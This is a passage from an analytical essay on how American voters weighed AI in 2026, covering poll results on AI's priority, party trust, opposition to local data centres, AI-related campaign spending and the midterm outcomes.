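Climate change is a good test of whether the lack of a party choice matters. Daniller and colleagues report that 24% of adults told Pew in July 2026 that they agreed with neither party on environment and climate policy, compared with 51% on AI. Democrats led by 14 points on climate, so voters who fear it have a party to choose. About half of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about climate change ending humanity. Yet only 1% named the environment in Gallup's September poll, the same share that named technology. A clear difference between the parties evidently isn't enough to make a feared danger a top priority.

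An issue can also rank high when voters trust neither party with it. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) found in October that 41% of adults trusted neither party to reduce corruption in government, yet government and its leaders top Gallup's list of problems. Gallup's question doesn't mention parties or voting. The lack of a choice between parties may stop AI from deciding votes, but it poorly explains why people don't think of AI when they answer Gallup's question.

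Nuclear war fits the same pattern as climate change. In 2023, 70% of Americans told YouGov that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Gallup's category for war in general, which would presumably include answers about nuclear war, reached only 5% in April 2026, when the country was fighting Iran. Americans therefore seem to treat AI, climate change and nuclear war in much the same way, which counts against any explanation that applies only to AI, such as its novelty. The comparison is imperfect, because people may have stopped thinking about nuclear weapons after living with them for 80 years.

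Competition from other problems clearly lowers AI's share. In October, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote when AP-NORC let them choose freely, while 6% put it in their top two in The Argument's poll. But prices and wars draw everyone's attention, whatever they think about extinction. Competition can therefore explain why the overall share is as low as 6%, but not why the two groups in The Argument's poll had such similar shares.

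There is better evidence that the harm feels distant. In March 2026, 21% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI affected their daily lives a lot, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen by 11 points. Most adults also expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. That share was up from 21% in April 2025, so the harm may be starting to feel closer.

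The Argument found another possible sign of this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. But machines were replacing manufacturing workers long before chatbots, so some voters may have been thinking of assembly-line robots.

Pollsters have done little to test whether people feel powerless. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 47% said that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, 5% said they did, and 46% didn't know enough to say. This shows distrust, but people can distrust AI's developers without feeling powerless. In the same poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. People who want more regulation presumably think it could help, though some may doubt they will get it.

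Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, point out that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters told Politico's pollster that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. We would expect this similarity if many people hold the belief loosely. We would also expect the share who express it to change with the wording of the question, as it does. Trump wants AI built fast and has called the campaign against it a conspiracy, so the belief would probably be less common among his voters if people let it guide their politics. But they had voted for him in 2024, when AI was barely an issue.

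People who are worried about AI in general hold policy views that fit the worry, so their pessimism isn't just a careless answer to a pollster. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI to have very negative effects on the country wanted more regulation, compared with 57% of those who expected equally good and bad effects. The belief that AI will end humanity seems less connected to what else people want.

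A single survey could help show whether so few worried voters put AI first because they think extinction is far off or because they hold the belief loosely. It would ask people who call extinction likely when they expect it, how sure they are, and what their priorities are. If those who expected it within ten years ranked AI much higher than those who expected it in a century, distance would be the better explanation. Loose belief would be the better explanation if AI's ranking depended more on how sure people were than on the date they gave.

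### Would a crisis change voters' priorities?

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* ruling of 2022. Jain says it was clear from polls that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. When the right ended, opinion "just collapsed". On this view, the danger from AI is still theoretical to most voters, and a real harm could quickly turn them against it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis would have that effect.

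The comparison works best for a sudden harm that voters can trace to someone. The Court changed the law on a single day, and most people knew which party had appointed the justices and wanted the ruling. Job losses from AI could build up over years, and workers might blame their employer, the economy or immigration. Half the public agrees with neither party on AI, so voters who became angry about AI might not know whom to vote against.

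Abortion also had large campaign organisations and committed voters on both sides for decades before 2022, while campaigners on AI have had only a few years to build anything similar. The comparison can't apply to extinction itself, because nobody would be left to vote. A smaller disaster would have to happen first, and people would have to see it as a warning of worse to come.

Warnings alone have not had this effect so far. Technology's share in Gallup's poll was still 1% in September 2026, the month AI company leaders issued their warnings. This fits Jain's view that voters respond to harm they can see, but it doesn't show how they would respond to such harm.

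Voters' answers about what they would want after a crisis are just as theoretical. The Argument found support for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, noted that a basic income could mean $15,000 or $50,000 a year, and that people have not yet thought through what they are supporting.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

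Polls differ on which party the public trusts more on AI. Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll published in mid-September (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 13 points in a Quinnipiac University poll (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). In October, Democrats led by 7 points in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

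| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers | Democrats' share among those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 6–12 July, adults | 22% | 23% | 51% neither | 49% |
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September, voters | 40% | 42% | 18% in total | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 29 September, registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion | 59% |
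| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, adults | 26% | 19% | 49% neither, 6% both | 58% |

Offering a "neither" option roughly halves the support for both parties on AI. Pew and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos offered one, and about half of adults chose it in each poll. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Of the 13 issues in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, AI had the largest share of adults who trusted neither party.

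The "neither" option doesn't explain why the polls disagree about which party leads on AI, because one of the two polls that offered it had the parties level and the other had Democrats ahead. The New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls differed by 15 points on AI, but not simply because Quinnipiac reached more Democrats. Democrats led on the economy by 7 points in the New York Times/Siena poll and 6 in Quinnipiac's, and they did slightly better on immigration in the New York Times/Siena poll.

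The parties were level in the two earliest polls, and Democrats led in the two latest. The 2-point Republican lead is within the margin of error, but the 7-point Democratic lead in October is larger than chance would normally produce. Trump attacked the warnings about AI in mid-September, which may have moved some voters away from his party on the issue. The difference may also be due to how the pollsters worded their questions.

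Rothschild reports that in the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. Rothschild also says both parties' positions are shifting, with Democrats divided on what to do and many Republicans more cautious than Trump.

People find it easier to choose when a pollster names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is large for an issue on which half the public agrees with neither party. Many respondents were probably judging Harris and Trump in general, since neither focused on AI regulation in 2024. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist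 who worked on the survey, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

### Data centres and regulation

Data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water, bring AI into local politics. In March 2026, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac they opposed an AI data centre in their community, while 24% supported one. In Annenberg's survey, which ended the same month, only 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% favoured them.

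Annenberg's neutral option explains most of the gap. It drew 30% of respondents, while Quinnipiac offered only support and opposition, and 11% of its respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 73% were opposed in Quinnipiac's poll and 70% in Annenberg's. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance, or could come from Quinnipiac's wording, "AI data center". The split among people who took a side is the more useful figure for estimating how many would vote against a data centre. Annenberg's finding that 31% strongly opposed one is a better guide to how many might go to a meeting about it.

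Quinnipiac read opponents three possible reasons, all about local effects, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the three concerned AI itself, so the poll can't show how many people also opposed the building because they disliked what it was for. Among supporters, 77% cited jobs.

Majorities of both parties opposed a local data centre (78% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans). In the same poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. By September, 71% of registered voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. A candidate with the majority view on AI could therefore appeal to voters in both parties, though other issues may decide their votes.

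Democrat Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's 2025 race for governor after linking high utility bills to data centres and saying the centres should pay their fair share, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

### AI in the campaign

Campaigns gave AI more attention in 2026 than voters' priorities would suggest. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

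Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. In almost half of the key House races, the Democratic Party's campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the messages it posts for friendly groups to use. Republicans also raised these issues, and a political group backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres. According to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

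Most of the campaigning these articles describe was about everyday harms such as higher electricity bills, although one advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns test their messages, so the general focus on everyday harms suggests that consultants also thought distant ones would sway fewer voters.

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. About $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation, mainly the Leading the Future network. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The other $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's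 influence. These include Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic and is separate from the London polling firm of the same name.

Most of the money in AI politics therefore came from people with a direct interest in the industry, on both sides of the argument. The amount they gave reflects how much AI matters to them, but is little evidence of how much it matters to voters.

### How many voters had AI in mind?

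Polls from the last weeks of the campaign and from election day produced very different figures.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October, national | Most important issue for their vote, in a free choice | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| New York Times/Siena, October, battleground states | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% picked AI |
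| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% picked AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll, November | How large a factor in their vote | 56% said crucial or major |

The first three results come from Hashim and colleagues and the fourth from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Gage gives the exit-poll figure and says the question covered AI and data centres together, while Reason says it covered only AI data centres. The gap between the 56% and the 3% again reflects the difference between rating issues and ranking them.

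AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, which Hashim and colleagues find remarkable. The ranking is weak evidence, because all four issues got less than 1% and a few respondents could change their order. It may still be remarkable that AI appeared at all, given that it influenced almost nobody's vote in 2024.

They also argue that a small group can matter if its members care enough. Abortion and gun safety have rarely been among most voters' top issues, yet voters committed to them have swung elections. If 3% of voters put AI first and a third of them switched from Republicans to Democrats because of it, the gap between the parties would move by 2 points, enough to decide a close seat. But Quinnipiac had Democrats 12 points ahead in late September, so a shift of that size could explain only a small part of their lead.

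The calculation leaves out voters for whom AI was one factor among several, who are much harder to count. Reason argues that anger about data centres added to wider anger about prices, because voters' main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills. Hashim and colleagues similarly think AI added to worries about corruption, jobs and bills. This is plausible, but prices would have been a leading issue even without AI, and neither article estimates how many votes the added anger affected.

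### What the results show

Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale counts 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

Several news organisations attributed more of the result to AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had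 hard-line policies on data centres. All three states have many data centres. But Democrats also won where data centres were not a prominent subject. The party had strong advantages everywhere, since only 34% of voters approved of Trump in Quinnipiac's September poll.

Much of the evidence for an AI effect can't separate AI from party. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by then to have lost had records as AI "boosters". For this to suggest that voters punished boosters, boosters would have to be less common among the House Republicans who kept their seats. If the same share of those members, 87%, were boosters, the records made no difference.

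Candidates backed by AI money also won or lost largely along party lines. According to Gage, Public First supported candidates in both parties who wanted AI safety rules. The Democrats won, while four of the five Republicans she names lost. The Republicans should have done better if voters had been choosing on AI safety. Leading the Future lost its biggest contest, the South Carolina Senate race, where Annie Andrews attacked the Republican as "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive races that the network entered and lost, while Hashim counts only South Carolina.

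Two groups that campaign against the AI industry claimed a perfect record because all 11 of their targets lost. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, was on both lists, so there were only ten different targets. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives some of the best evidence on individual voters. Large majorities opposed a data centre in their community, and most opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For them, at least, opposition to data centres mostly did not determine which candidate they chose.

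Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a poll for the campaign group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an interest in the result, and voters can prefer a party on data centres without that issue deciding their vote.

However, Reason reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Democrats had less to gain from attacking data centres because Republicans had also turned against them. Democrats may also have used the message more in difficult districts, where they would have done worse anyway. A fair test would compare similar districts, or show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters.

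### When data centres were the only question

Local ballot measures came closest to a direct vote on AI. Gage reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason counts two industry victories. Most of the measures proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

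These votes are good evidence that people will act against data centres, but they overstate national opposition because campaigners usually put measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong, sometimes in response to a particular project. A resident may also vote to block a data centre because it could raise her electricity bill, without having a view on whether AI companies should slow down.

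A ballot measure on a data centre removes several of the obstacles that may keep AI low among voters' priorities. The harm is local, and voters don't have to weigh it against grocery prices or decide which party to trust. They can also vote directly to stop the project, so they have less reason to feel powerless. Suppose Marlene, the invented respondent, lives in one of the Ohio towns. She could vote against the data centre and then choose a candidate for Congress because of grocery prices, without changing her mind about AI.

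Because a measure changes all of these conditions at once, the results can't show which one matters most. The next Congress may provide a better test of one of them, the lack of a choice between the parties. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the congressional agenda in January 2027, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that Democrats will divide over what to do. If the two parties take clearly different positions and the share of voters who agree with neither falls, but AI still ranks no higher with voters, the lack of a party choice will look like an even weaker explanation.
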